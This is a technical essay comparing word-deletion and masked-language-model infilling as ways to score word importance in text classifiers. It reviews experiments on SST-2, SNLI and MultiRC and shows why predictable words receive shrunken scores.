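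Ravuru and Srivastava tested eight groups of sentiment words, such as "superb" and "excellent", in long film reviews. The words correlated strongly with the label, but removing them changed BERT's output by an average of only 0.67 percentage points. This small change indicates that the classifier did not need those particular words. It could still rely heavily on praise in general, because the edits had to preserve each review's overall sentiment, so other words of praise or blame remained or replaced the old ones. The researchers conclude that the classifier does not exploit the words as spurious cues. At one point they also say it has learned to ignore them, which is a stronger claim than the result supports.

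Negation is the most common case of words that work together. Replacing "not" lowers the probability of a positive label in "not bad" but raises it in "not good". The average score of "not" over many reviews could therefore be near zero even if the word had a large effect in every one. Context can also remove the effect. Joshi and colleagues pair a premise about a happy woman with a hypothesis in which she angrily remarks that something "will not work". The contradiction comes from "angrily", so the correct label would be the same without "not". The effect of a name can also depend on context. "Titanic" normally has no bearing on a review's sentiment, but it does when the reviewer says that another film is on a similar level.

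### Weak words

A word can also get a score that seems to have the wrong sign. Kim and colleagues looked at reviews that called something a "bit disappointing" and found that "bit" counted against the negative label. They attribute this to more assertive words such as "very", which could have replaced "bit" and would have made the review more negative. "Bit" is milder than those alternatives, though it is not a positive word.

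The score depends on which alternatives the masked model proposes. If it had put most of its probability on "little", which means much the same, the score would have been close to zero. Similarly, if the classifier returns 0.90 for "a good film" and 0.98 for "a brilliant film", and the masked model mostly proposes words like "brilliant", then "good" gets a negative score for the positive label, even though it is mild praise. An analyst who sees only the score may suspect a fault in the classifier, so it helps to print the most likely replacements and the classifier's output for each beside it.

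## Whether replacements must read as natural text

Deleting a word is much cheaper than replacing it. Scoring every word of a 20-word review takes 21 runs of the classifier and no language model. The deletion score, which is the change in output when a word goes and nothing takes its place, is also just as causal as the replacement score. The case for paying more rests on three premises:

1. Deleting a word often leaves out-of-distribution text, meaning text unlike anything the classifier was trained on.
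2. The classifier's output on such text depends partly on its oddness, and by enough to distort the score.
3. Putting a plausible word in the gap avoids this distortion without adding another one as large.

If all three are true, a deletion score mixes the effect of losing the word with the effect of breaking the sentence, and infilling better isolates the effect of losing the word.

### How broken text could distort a score

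Harbecke and Alt illustrate the problem with an imaginary classifier that labels every ungrammatical sentence as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" as positive but labels "It's a" as negative.

Suppose this classifier gives "It's a masterpiece" a 0.95 probability of being positive and any broken sentence a probability of 0.10. Deleting "masterpiece" produces a score of 0.85, and so does deleting "a", because "It's masterpiece" is broken too. Suppose it also gives "It's a failure" a 0.95 probability of being negative. Any broken version has a 0.90 probability of being negative, so every word scores 0.05. Every word therefore looks important in a favourable review and unimportant in a hostile one, whatever it means.

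Kim and colleagues replaced the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" with BERT's padding symbol, which normally fills the unused space after a short text. The classifier's probability of a positive label fell from 0.979 to 0.890. With "a" in place of the comma, it was 0.977. A comma carries almost no sentiment, so most of the fall probably came from the padding symbol. They also cite a finding by Hendrycks and Gimpel that neural networks tend to be less confident about out-of-distribution inputs. If that holds for text classifiers, deletion will tend to exaggerate the importance of words that hardly matter.

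Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that broken text is a problem but reject the usual explanation. Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that when a model does worse on an input with parts removed, it is unclear whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop. Hase and colleagues reply that in a single trained model there are no two causes to separate, because removing the word is what changed the output. They argue that the output the model would have given if such text had been familiar belongs to a different model with different training.

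Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect a score to reflect what the classifier learned from its training data. On text unlike that data, the classifier's output depends more on accidents, such as the random starting values of its parameters and the order of the training examples. They imagine a classifier that has learned the sentiment of single words. An analyst scores each word by replacing it with the mask symbol, so every score subtracts the same number, the classifier's output for the mask symbol alone. Because no training example contained that symbol, two classifiers could have learned the same thing about every word and still produce different scores.

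This version of the argument is stronger because it explains how a real causal effect can still mislead. It does not establish how large the distortion is in practice.

### Evidence for infilling

Importance scores are hard to test because nobody knows the true importance of each word to a neural network. Kim and colleagues used an indirect test, the area under the replacement curve. They ranked a review's words by score, replaced the top word with one sampled from BERT, and recorded the classifier's probability for its original label. They then replaced the next word as well, and so on until a fifth of the tokens had changed. A good ranking should make the probability fall quickly, which leaves a small area under the curve.

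Over 700 SST-2 sentences, the average area was 0.4972 when the scores came from infilling, 0.5170 when they came from replacing words with the unknown-word symbol, and 0.5284 when they came from replacing words with the padding symbol. The paper calls the padding symbol "zero" because it is item zero in BERT's vocabulary.

Another comparison used people's sentiment ratings of individual words in the Stanford reviews. Across 500 sentences, words rated neutral got an average score of 0.053 from infilling and 0.175 from padding. In a sample of 100 sentences, the ten highest-scoring tokens in each sentence included 72 percent of the positive words with infilling and 64 percent with padding. SST-2 sentences are around 20 tokens long, so ten tokens picked at random would include roughly half of the positive words.

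All three results favour infilling, but the neutral-word result is weak evidence because a method that gave every word a smaller score would also do well on it. Kim and colleagues also tested two special symbols but did not test deleting the word, which is the simplest alternative.

### A test that favours its own kind of edit

Pham and colleagues reproduced the result and added plain deletion. They also ran the area test in two ways, filling each gap with BERT's most likely word or deleting the words. In the table, smaller areas are better. The RoBERTa rows repeat the SST-2 experiment with replacement words from RoBERTa.

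| Data | How the test edits text | Infilling scores | Padding scores | Unknown-word scores | Deletion scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Infills | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| SST-2 | Deletes | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| SNLI | Infills | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| SNLI | Deletes | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | Infills | 0.480 | 0.504 | 0.509 | 0.500 |
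| SST-2, RoBERTa | Deletes | 0.498 | 0.452 | 0.460 | 0.442 |

Infilling scores come first whenever the test infills and last whenever it deletes. Deletion scores come first whenever the test deletes.

Deletion scores have an advantage in the deletion test. The word with the highest deletion score is, by definition, the one whose removal leaves the lowest probability. The test begins by removing that word and recording the probability, so no other ranking can produce a lower first point. The advantage is less certain at later points because words interact, but the test stops after only four deletions in a 20-token review. Infilling scores have a similar advantage when the test infills, because they already measure how far the output falls when BERT fills the gap.

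Kim and colleagues' figure of 0.4972 is therefore reproducible, but neither it nor the deletion rows show whether infilling or deletion is better at finding the words a classifier relies on. Pham and colleagues point out that the same bias affects other common tests, including comprehensiveness, which measures how far the classifier's confidence falls without the top-ranked words, and sufficiency, which measures how much confidence remains when only those words are kept.

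### Removing words and retraining

Remove-and-retrain, a test that Hooker and colleagues devised for images, is meant to avoid this problem by training new classifiers on edited inputs. Applied to text, it scores the words in every training and test example, deletes the top-scoring words from each, trains new classifiers on what is left, and measures their accuracy. If the scores picked out the important words, the new classifiers should be less accurate because they have less to learn from. Unfamiliarity with the gaps should not lower their accuracy, because they trained on texts with gaps.

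Pham and colleagues ran this test on SST-2 with five new classifiers for each condition, then repeated it with BERT filling the gaps. The classifiers averaged 92.6 percent accuracy on unaltered text. Lower figures in the table mean the scores identified more of the useful words.

| Top-scoring words removed | Treatment of the gaps | Infilling scores | Deletion scores | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
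| 10% | Left empty | 76.2 | 74.6 | 89.2 |
| 20% | Left empty | 70.1 | 68.9 | 87.8 |
| 30% | Left empty | 66.5 | 67.9 | 85.6 |
| 10% | Filled by BERT | 77.4 | 76.8 | 89.4 |
| 20% | Filled by BERT | 71.6 | 72.0 | 88.2 |
| 30% | Filled by BERT | 67.7 | 67.6 | 85.2 |

Both methods did far better than chance, and neither clearly beat the other. The only statistically significant difference favoured leaving the gaps empty over infilling them, when 10 percent of the words were removed (74.59 against 76.22, p = 0.037). This is weak evidence, because with six independent comparisons and no real difference, at least one would reach p < 0.05 about a quarter of the time. A draw is still a poor result for infilling, which requires running a masked language model while deletion does not.

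The retraining test also has weaknesses, and *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) describes three. It measures new classifiers rather than the one the analyst wants to explain. It can underestimate a method when words are redundant, because a new classifier can learn from "excellent" after the test has removed "superb". It also leaks the correct label, because the analyst computes scores for a particular label. The choice of words to remove therefore depends on that label, and a new classifier may be able to learn from the pattern of gaps.

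One of Pham and colleagues' other results looks like a leak of this kind. When they ranked words with LIME, the accuracy of the new classifiers rose from 75.3 to 77.5 percent as the share of deleted words rose from 20 to 30 percent. Deleting more words should not make the task easier unless the gaps give information about the label.

### Agreement with human highlights

Pham and colleagues also compared the scores with words that people had marked as important. They took these words from the phrase ratings in the Stanford reviews, from a version of SNLI in which workers highlighted the words that justify each label, and from MultiRC, a collection of reading-comprehension questions whose examples average 299 tokens. For each method, they set negative scores to zero and picked the cut-off that made the high-scoring words best match the highlights. Overlap in the table is the number of words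 that both the method and the people marked, divided by the number that either marked.

| Data | Overlap, infilling scores | Overlap, deletion scores |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.238 | 0.276 |
| SNLI, words marked by at least two people | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| SNLI, words marked by three people | 0.281 | 0.341 |
| MultiRC | 0.044 | 0.089 |

Deletion has the higher overlap in every row. In the film reviews, infilling was slightly more precise, since people had marked 51 percent of the words it picked, against 48 percent for deletion. But infilling picked only 52 percent of the marked words, while deletion picked 61 percent. One reason is that infilling gives low scores to words that BERT can easily guess, which was also a disadvantage in a check that randomised part of the classifier.

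Scoring a method by its agreement with people can penalize an accurate method, because it would score lower for correctly highlighting a misleading cue that the classifier uses, such as Spielberg's name. Kim and colleagues' word-rating results have the same weakness, so this kind of evidence gives neither side strong support. The retraining test has flaws, but it is more relevant because it doesn't assume that classifiers use the same words as people.

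### One missing word or many

Why did more natural text bring no benefit? Pham and colleagues measured how much accuracy their classifiers lost on edited texts, without any retraining.

| Edit | Film reviews | SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.52 points | 4.92 points | 1.10 points |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.20 points | 4.86 points | 0.24 points |
| Many tokens deleted, as in LIME | 16.38 points | 25.74 points | 17.85 points |

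Deleting one token did little harm, and replacing it did only slightly less harm. They conclude that single deletions don't disrupt a classifier enough to require realistic replacements. This evidence doesn't affect the first premise, since "It's a" is still an odd review. It weakens the second premise, that the oddness is enough to distort the score, but only for single words.

Even there, accuracy misses changes in probability that leave the predicted label the same. When the padding symbol lowered the probability for "great fun" from 0.979 to 0.890, the label stayed positive, so accuracy would not change. On the log-odds scale that Pham and colleagues used for their scores, the same fall is 2.5 units. A small loss of accuracy can therefore accompany sizeable distortions in the scores of individual words.

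Other results suggest that the choice of edit affects the scores. Harbecke and Alt calculated the correlation between infilling and deletion scores within each sentence and averaged the results. The average was 0.60 for MultiNLI, 0.52 for SST-2, and only 0.25 for CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. CoLA is unusual because its classifier has seen many ungrammatical sentences in training and because deleting a word can change the correct label.

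If the two kinds of score differ this much and still perform about equally well in the retraining test, infilling may be removing one distortion and adding another of similar size. Pham and colleagues trace part of the problem to the low scores of predictable words, which fits this explanation. I think their evidence then counts at least as much against the third premise, that infilling adds no comparable distortion, as against the second.

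When many words are removed at once, however, filling the gaps improved the results. LIME made 1,000 versions of each review, with about half the words missing on average, and estimated each word's importance by comparing the versions that contained it with those that didn't. Pham and colleagues had BERT fill these gaps with its most likely words and repeated the retraining test. For the test, they removed 10, 20 or 30 percent of the words and either left the gaps empty, filled them with ordinary BERT, or filled them with a BERT fine-tuned on SST-2. The infilled version of LIME did better in all nine comparisons. The margin ranged from 0.1 to 6.6 points and was largest when 30 percent of the words were deleted and the gaps left empty. The infilled version did better even when the test left gaps empty, so the gain can't be explained by LIME and the test both filling gaps with BERT.

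The gain did not extend to overlap with human highlights, which on film reviews was 0.317 with infilling and 0.319 without. Still, the retraining results and the large accuracy losses suggest that broken text is a serious problem for methods that remove many words and a smaller one for the single-word score.

### Changing the classifier instead of the text

If classifiers behave erratically on text with gaps, another remedy is to train them on such text. Hase and colleagues call this counterfactual training. They add a copy of every training example with the same label, but hide words at random so that only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent remain. The classifier learns to handle missing words, so its output on text with gaps reflects its training.

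On six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points. When Hase and colleagues then hid random words from SNLI examples, the new classifiers were up to 22.9 points more accurate than standard ones. How they hid a word (by deleting it, masking it or blanking out its numerical representation) also no longer made much difference.

The training also had a large effect on tests of importance scores. Hase and colleagues searched for the words whose removal would lower the classifier's confidence the most. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing the words found by a random search lowered confidence by an average of 56 points for a standard classifier and 32 points for one with the new training. They take the difference as a sign that unfamiliar inputs heavily influence such tests. That is plausible, but a classifier trained to cope with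 missing words may also learn to spread its reliance over more words, which would also make the drop smaller.

Madsen and colleagues extended the idea by masking anywhere from none to all of the words in half the examples of each training batch. RoBERTa classifiers trained this way lost no accuracy on average across 16 datasets, but they needed about twice as many passes through the data. They then used a statistical test to compare the network's internal activity on masked texts with its activity on held-out examples. The test consistently classed masked texts as familiar only after the new training. With every word masked, ordinary classifiers did worse than always picking the most common label.

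They also found that masking one word at a time became one of the best ways to score importance. On SST-2 it scored 51.6 on their scale, while the best gradient-based method scored 31.8. Gradients measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word. But their test also masks words to rank the methods, so masking scores have the same built-in advantage that Pham and colleagues found in the deletion test.

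If a classifier is trained on text with gaps, gaps are no longer unfamiliar input, and scoring a word takes only one run of the classifier. But this requires control over training. An auditor who wants to know what an existing classifier relies on can't retrain it, because the result would be a different classifier that might rely on different words. The auditor still has to choose between deleting words and infilling them.

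An experiment by Hase and colleagues seems to show that infilling is the wrong choice. They removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of a text's tokens at random, using five methods, and used the classifier's accuracy to measure how familiar the resulting texts were to it. The classifier was regularly more than 10 points less accurate with BERT infilling than with the best method, which was either the mask symbol or a setting that makes the network ignore the removed tokens. They recommended those two methods for classifiers without the special training.

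But this comparison has two problems. First, BERT may turn a negative review into a positive one when it fills half the gaps, and the classifier should then change its prediction, however natural the text is. Second, Hase and colleagues tested the other four methods by hiding ten random sets of words in each text and taking the majority prediction. Infilling was so slow that they used only one set, so it didn't benefit from a vote. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which texts are more natural.

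### Newer models

Most of these classifiers were built on BERT or RoBERTa, and each was trained for one task. Many people now classify text by giving instructions to a general-purpose language model, and deleting words may be riskier with this approach.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared two versions of Gemma-2b, a model with about two billion parameters that predicts text from left to right. One was fine-tuned on SST-2, and the other had only general training in following instructions. They ranked the words of each review with several importance methods, edited the top 10 to 50 percent, and calculated how improbable the edited text was under each model. A text counted as out-of-distribution if it was more improbable than 99 percent of the original reviews.

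| Edit | Out-of-distribution for the fine-tuned model | Out-of-distribution for the instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 0.3% to 2.3% | 19.9% to 81.4% |
| Words replaced by the mask symbol | 0% to 0.5% | 93.3% to 98.5% |
| Words rewritten by a language model | 0.4% to 2.0% | 1.3% to 10.9% |

The ranges cover three of the importance methods. For the instruction-following model, the importance method that seemed best also depended on how the words were edited. The rankings of the methods agreed closely when language models rewrote the words, but not when Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh deleted or masked them. For the fine-tuned model, the rankings agreed for every type of edit.

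Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain the low figures for the fine-tuned model by citing evidence that fine-tuning erodes a model's general knowledge of language, which it needs to recognise odd text. The model may therefore no longer detect the oddness, but the oddness could still affect its classifications. The figures for the other model are more informative, although they involve edits to at least a tenth of the words and don't show what happens when only one word is changed.

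*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025), which studies models that write free text, similarly warns that leaving words out of a prompt often breaks its grammar and can make the model's response erratic. Its method uses GPT-4o mini to write neutral replacements that keep the sentence intact. Because "neutral" is hard to define, another version uses antonyms.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent repeat of the many-words experiment. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps in LIME's edited texts and compared the resulting scores with human highlights. Half the infills were meant to preserve the classifier's label and half to reverse it. The figures below are the chance that a highlighted word outranks an unhighlighted one, so random scores would give 0.5.

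| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with words deleted | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LIME with gaps filled by Claude | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| LIME with free paraphrases | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Shapley values with words deleted | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |

Infilling did best on all three tasks. The paraphrases were also fluent, but they did worse than deletion on film reviews. Mihaila and colleagues attribute this to the way paraphrasing changes vocabulary, syntax and tone together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one word. A replacement therefore has to leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, and reading naturally is not enough.

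The improvement over LIME is less impressive than its size suggests, because standard LIME did much worse than random on two tasks. Shapley values, which also came from deleting words, did slightly better than random on those tasks, so something other than deletion must have hurt LIME's performance. On the grammaticality task, every sentence in the sample was ungrammatical to begin with, so deleting words rarely made it grammatical and gave LIME little information.

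The scores may also agree with people's judgements because Claude can predict which words people find important, even if the classifier doesn't rely on those words. The method deliberately hides words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, and gives Claude a target label. Mihaila and colleagues also refined the prompts on examples with marked words. The study covered only 150 texts, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifiers were still BERT models.

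These newer studies give more reason to use fluent text when many words change, especially for general-purpose models. They don't repeat Pham and colleagues' single-word comparison, so it remains unclear whether one missing word would affect a modern instruction-following classifier as little as it affects a fine-tuned BERT.

### What fluent text can still lack

A replacement can be grammatical and still be wrong for the kind of text. Pham and colleagues point out that BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, so its predictions may not suit film reviews. When Kim and colleagues used a version of BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, the scores of "film" and "movie" fell sharply. They expected scores to improve as language models got better at predicting the missing words.

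Pham and colleagues used a fine-tuned BERT to replace the words that LIME removes. It beat ordinary BERT in five of nine retraining comparisons but matched human highlights slightly less well. A closer fit to the domain clearly changes the scores, but there is little evidence so far that it makes them more accurate.

Replacements may also fail to make sense. Harbecke and Alt concede that a language model can produce grammatical text that is meaningless for the task, and that even good models sometimes get the grammar wrong. In their example, BERT's most frequent replacement for "forced" produced "familiar, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a critic is unlikely to write. Another replacement was "yes". Averaging over many draws reduces the effect of any one replacement, but an analyst who never reads the infilled texts won't know how many are strange.

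The last danger is that fluent replacements vary too little, because a language model tends to choose words close in meaning to the original. Mihaila and colleagues noticed this when they wanted infills that would reverse a review's label. The model might replace "terrible" with "poor" rather than "great", so they had to forbid synonyms for important words. "Poor" reads naturally in the sentence, but it hardly tests whether the classifier relies on "terrible", because a classifier that depends heavily on negative adjectives would give almost the same output for both.

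## Why predictable words receive low scores

Both published methods allow the masked language model to replace a word with itself, which tests nothing because the text doesn't change. The model often puts most of its probability on the original word, and this pulls the word's score towards zero.

### The arithmetic

Write p for the masked model's probability for the original word, and A for the classifier's average output over all the other words, weighted by their probabilities. The average over every replacement, including the original, is p · f(x) + (1 − p) · A. Subtracting this from f(x) gives

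score = (1 − p) · [f(x) − A]

The term in brackets is the difference between the output with this word and the output with other words, which is what a study of reliance aims to measure. The factor in front of it depends only on the masked model. As p approaches 1, the score approaches zero, however large the difference is. Janzing and colleagues describe two inputs that are always equal, which is the limiting case where p is exactly 1.

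Pham and colleagues hid "stepping" in a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. BERT gave the word a probability of 0.9793, followed by "rolling" at 0.0050 and "casting" at 0.0021. In an SNLI premise about people preparing hot air balloons for takeoff, BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997.

Suppose a classifier depends entirely on the hidden word, outputting 1 with that word and 0 with any other. "Stepping" then scores 0.0207 and "hot" scores 0.0003, while a word that the classifier ignores scores 0. If an analyst draws 100 random replacements for "hot", there is a 97 percent chance that all of them are "hot". The estimated score is then exactly zero, as it would be for an ignored word.

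### Log odds shrink less

The identity holds for differences in probability, but Kim and colleagues and Pham and colleagues report log odds. If every other word gives an output of 0, the log-odds score is

log₂ [ 1 + (1 − p) / (p · (1 − f(x))) ]

The result depends on how 1 − p, the masked model's total probability for other words, compares with 1 − f(x), the classifier's total probability for other labels. The table applies the formula to BERT's probabilities for the words in the two examples.

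| Hidden word | BERT's probability for it | Largest possible score in probability | Log-odds score if f(x) = 0.99 | Log-odds score if f(x) = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| balloons | 0.9628 | 0.037 | 2.28 | 8.60 |
| stone | 0.9760 | 0.024 | 1.79 | 7.95 |
| stepping | 0.9793 | 0.021 | 1.64 | 7.73 |
| air | 0.9877 | 0.012 | 1.17 | 6.97 |
| hot | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.04 | 2.00 |

When the classifier's output is 0.99, "stepping" can still get a visible score of about 1.6 units, while "hot" can get only 0.04. A very confident classifier can give even "hot" a score of 2, but these scores are far too small. If the output were 0.99 with "stepping" and 0.01 with every other word, the published formula would give "stepping" a score of 1.6, while comparing it with only the other words would give 13.3.

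Pham and colleagues found that when BERT's top prediction was the original word, BERT gave it an average probability of at least 0.81 on each of three datasets. They conclude that such a word cannot score above 0.19. This limit applies only to scores measured as differences in probability. In log odds, a word with a BERT probability of 0.81 could score as much as 4.6 if the classifier's original output was 0.99. The limit is also based on an average, so a word that BERT predicts correctly with a probability below 0.81 can exceed it on either scale.

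### How often BERT restores the word

Pham and colleagues hid one word at a time and checked whether BERT's most likely replacement was the original.

| | Film reviews | SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess is the original word, all tokens | 49% | 59% | 65% |
| First guess is the original word, tokens people marked as important | 41% | 43% | 69% |
| BERT's average probability for a correct first guess | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

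Many of the words in the first row must be punctuation and words like "of", which may well deserve low scores. The second row is more worrying because it covers words that people thought decisive. MultiRC has the highest rates, and Pham and colleagues explain that a longer text gives BERT more evidence about the missing word, so the flaw should be worse for long documents than for single sentences.

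The sizes of the scores partly fit this explanation. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average size of a replacement score in MultiRC was 0.02, compared with 0.09 for deletion scores, which do not depend on p. In film reviews the figures were 0.17 and 0.22. In SNLI both were 0.15, even though BERT restored 59 percent of the words. Predictability is therefore not the only thing that affects a score's size. Redundancy may explain some of the MultiRC result, since a long passage often repeats the information in any one word.

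### Scrambling the classifier

If a word's score describes the classifier, randomizing part of the classifier should change the score. Pham and colleagues tested this by randomizing the last layer of their classifiers, three times for each task, and comparing each word's score before and after.

| | Replacement scores | Deletion scores |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: scores that changed sign | 62% | 71% |
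| SNLI: scores that changed sign | 50% | 56% |
| Film reviews: average change in score | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| SNLI: average change in score | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The scores for "hot" and "air" stayed near zero all three times. Pham and colleagues conclude that replacement scores are insensitive to the classifier and attribute this to predictable words.

The rows on sign changes do not support that explanation well. The factor 1 − p is never negative, so it can shrink a score but not reverse its sign. Unless many scores were exactly zero, something else must have made replacement scores change sign less often. More sign changes are also not clearly better, because two unrelated sets of scores, each half positive and half negative, would differ in sign half the time.

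The average changes are better evidence. If p is the same before and after the scrambling, the factor 1 − p shrinks a score and the change in that score by the same proportion. Smaller scores tend to change less, but in SNLI replacement scores changed less even though the two methods' scores had the same average size. The flaw follows from the formula, and the experiment only helps show how much it matters in practice.

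### Is a low score a mistake?

Harbecke noticed that BERT sometimes restores the original word with very high probability, and he defended the low score that results. He argued that such a word adds negligible information because the rest of the sentence already supplies it. This fits Harbecke and Alt's definition of the score as the value of the information that a word adds for the model.

Statisticians use a similar measure for tables of data. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes a test of how much a model that predicts promotion relies on information available only from measurements of wealth. The test swaps the wealth values of people who match on every other feature and records how much worse the model performs. If the other features determine wealth exactly, the swap changes nothing and the measure shows no reliance, even if the model uses only the wealth column.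 *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) similarly notes that a feature may add no predictive value once all the others are known, if they carry the same information.

Harbecke's defence is sound if the question is what a word adds to its context. But a classifier can depend on the literal word "hot" even when any reader could have guessed it. Two classifiers may behave very differently when "hot" changes, yet the method will give the word a score close to zero for both. *Null importance* formally distinguishes a feature the function never depends on from one that adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye advise against benchmarking methods together unless they target the same kind of irrelevance.

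It is somewhat unfair to fault Harbecke and Alt's score for missing a classifier's reliance on a word, because they defined the score as a measure of the information a word adds. The criticism applies more to Kim and colleagues, who present their scores as a way to find the reasons for a classifier's predictions and to debug the classifier.

### Four remedies and their costs

The method can exclude the original word from the replacements, as Joshi and colleagues do when they measure a word's effect on the correct label. This only requires dividing the probability-scale score by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the original word. The result is exactly f(x) − A, the output for the original text minus the average output for the other replacements. In "good film, but very glum", 34 of the 100 draws for "good" repeated the word. The other replacements that Harbecke lists give an average output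 of about 0.54, compared with 0.98 for the original. If the unlisted draws had the same average, "good" would score about 0.29 with the repeats and 0.44 without them.

Pham and colleagues object that the remaining words have a total probability of about zero, so using them would bring back the unnatural text that infilling was meant to avoid. This is a serious problem for "hot", where the next candidate, "compressed", has a probability of 0.0001. It is much less serious when the original word has a probability of 0.82, the average for correct guesses in film reviews, because 18 percent is left for other words. Small remainders also make the estimate unreliable. A hundred draws for "stepping" will contain about two other words on average, and a probability cut-off of 0.001 leaves no candidate for "hot" other than the word itself.

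Excluding only the original word may achieve little, because BERT may also predict near-copies of it. BERT's second choice after "balloons" was "balloon", with a probability of 0.0282. If the analyst excluded only the plural, "balloon" would hold 76 percent of the remaining probability. The same arithmetic applies to any group of words that the classifier treats exactly like the original, with p as their total probability.

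BERT can restore "stepping" because "stone" is still visible. Hiding the whole phrase removes that clue, and Pham and colleagues suggest that infilling may work better for phrases than for single words. If BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 0.05 with both words hidden, the pair would have a probability of about 0.049, because "stone" has a probability of 0.976 once "stepping" is back in place. The score would then keep 95 percent of the gap.

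A score for a whole phrase doesn't show the analyst which word mattered. Harbecke also warns that the language model's errors may accumulate when it replaces several words. Phrases can also be predictable. In one SNLI pair, both sentences mention "John Deere equipment", so hiding the phrase in the hypothesis leaves a copy in the premise that the language model can use to predict it.

An analyst can flatten the distribution to give unlikely words more weight, for example by taking the square root of every probability and rescaling the results to add up to one. This is risky because the vocabulary is so large. If the 0.0003 that BERT leaves for words other than "hot" were spread evenly over the other 30,521 items, taking square roots would lower the weight of "hot" to 0.25. The other three-quarters would go to words that BERT had given almost no probability. Real distributions are less even,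 but Balkır and colleagues found that flattening BERT's output made the infills disfluent in unpredictable ways. Giving all words equal weight, the extreme version of flattening, failed in Kim and colleagues' tests.

Balkır and colleagues switched to a model that writes infills of varying length after BERT put nearly all its probability on one or a few common words. The new infills were more varied, but their quality was mixed and tended to fall as the number of infills rose. A generator that is only better at predicting words would make the problem worse, because it would give the original word a higher probability. Pham and colleagues note that even a perfect masked model would have this flaw.

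Each of the four fixes has a drawback, but the analyst can detect the problem without extra computation, because the masked model returns p before the classifier runs. Reporting p beside each score would distinguish a word that made no difference from one that the method hardly tested. The spread of the outputs also helps, because it shrinks more slowly than the score as p rises. For a classifier that depends entirely on "stepping", the score is 0.02 and the spread is 0.14.

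### Cues that the context gives away

Because of this flaw, the method can miss spurious cues. If a cue usually appears in the same surroundings, a masked language model can restore it, so its score will be low even if the classifier relies on it heavily. This argument is based on the formula, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Pham and colleagues tested it on known cues.

Suppose a sentiment classifier returns 0.90 for positive when a review names Spielberg and 0.60 when it names anyone else. If the review mentions only his surname, the masked model might give the surname a probability of 0.02, and the score would be 0.29. If the review says "Steven Spielberg", the first name might raise that probability to 0.90, and the score would fall to 0.03. The classifier relies equally on the surname in both reviews. An analyst who ranks words by their average score would rank "Spielberg" lower the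 more often critics write the full name.

Some cues consist of repeated words, which are especially easy to restore. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and tested it on pairs whose hypothesis used only words from the premise. The model correctly classified 99 percent of the entailments but only 13 percent of the other pairs, which suggests that it treated shared words as a sign of entailment. When an analyst hides a shared word in the hypothesis, the masked model can often copy it from the premise. The replacement test may therefore give low scores to the words that make up the cue.

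Fine-tuning the masked model on the task's texts may make this worse. In film reviews, the model learns which names and stock phrases critics use together, including those that go with praise. If Pham and colleagues measured BERT's loss in natural logarithms, as is usual, their tuning raised the geometric mean probability of a hidden word by about 23 percent.

Kim and colleagues welcomed the lower scores of "film" and "movie" after tuning, but a language model tuned on film reviews is likely to predict "film". The scores could have fallen because the tuned model's replacements were more suitable, or only because it restored the original word more often. The scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and if the classifier did rely on "film", tuning would have helped to hide that.

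A planted cue could test this argument. In a study of how to remove such cues, Joshi and colleagues added two exclamation marks to a quarter of their MultiNLI hypotheses and arranged for 90 percent of those pairs to be neutral. A researcher could train a classifier on similar data, confirm that it relies on the marks, and compute the marks' replacement scores with an ordinary and a tuned masked model. If the argument is right, hiding one mark and leaving the other visible should give a much lower score than hiding both, particularly after tuning.

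## Whether the replacement leaves the correct label unchanged

An analyst can compute a replacement score without knowing the correct label of any infilled text. To call a large score a fault, the analyst must also assume label invariance, meaning that the replacement leaves the correct label unchanged. If the correct label has changed, the classifier's output should change too.

Training a masked language model doesn't guarantee that its replacements will keep the correct label unchanged, because opposites often fit a gap equally well. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example "the food was good", in which BERT may replace "good" with "bad". The same problem occurs in Kim and colleagues' "great fun" review, where "not" was one of BERT's candidates. With that replacement, the review says that something is clearly not great fun, so the classifier was right to lower its probability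 of a positive label to 0.457, which is, if anything, still too high.

### Four possible outcomes

If the classifier was right about the original text, a replacement has four possible outcomes.

| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct label stays the same** | Correct: "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" becomes "cold, familiar and thoroughly condescending", and the prediction is still negative | Error: "Skip the film" becomes "Skip the films", and the prediction changes from negative to positive |
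| **Correct label changes** | Error: "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" becomes "Spielberg's new film is dreadful", and the prediction is still positive | Correct: "clearly, great fun" becomes "clearly not great fun", and the prediction changes from positive to negative |

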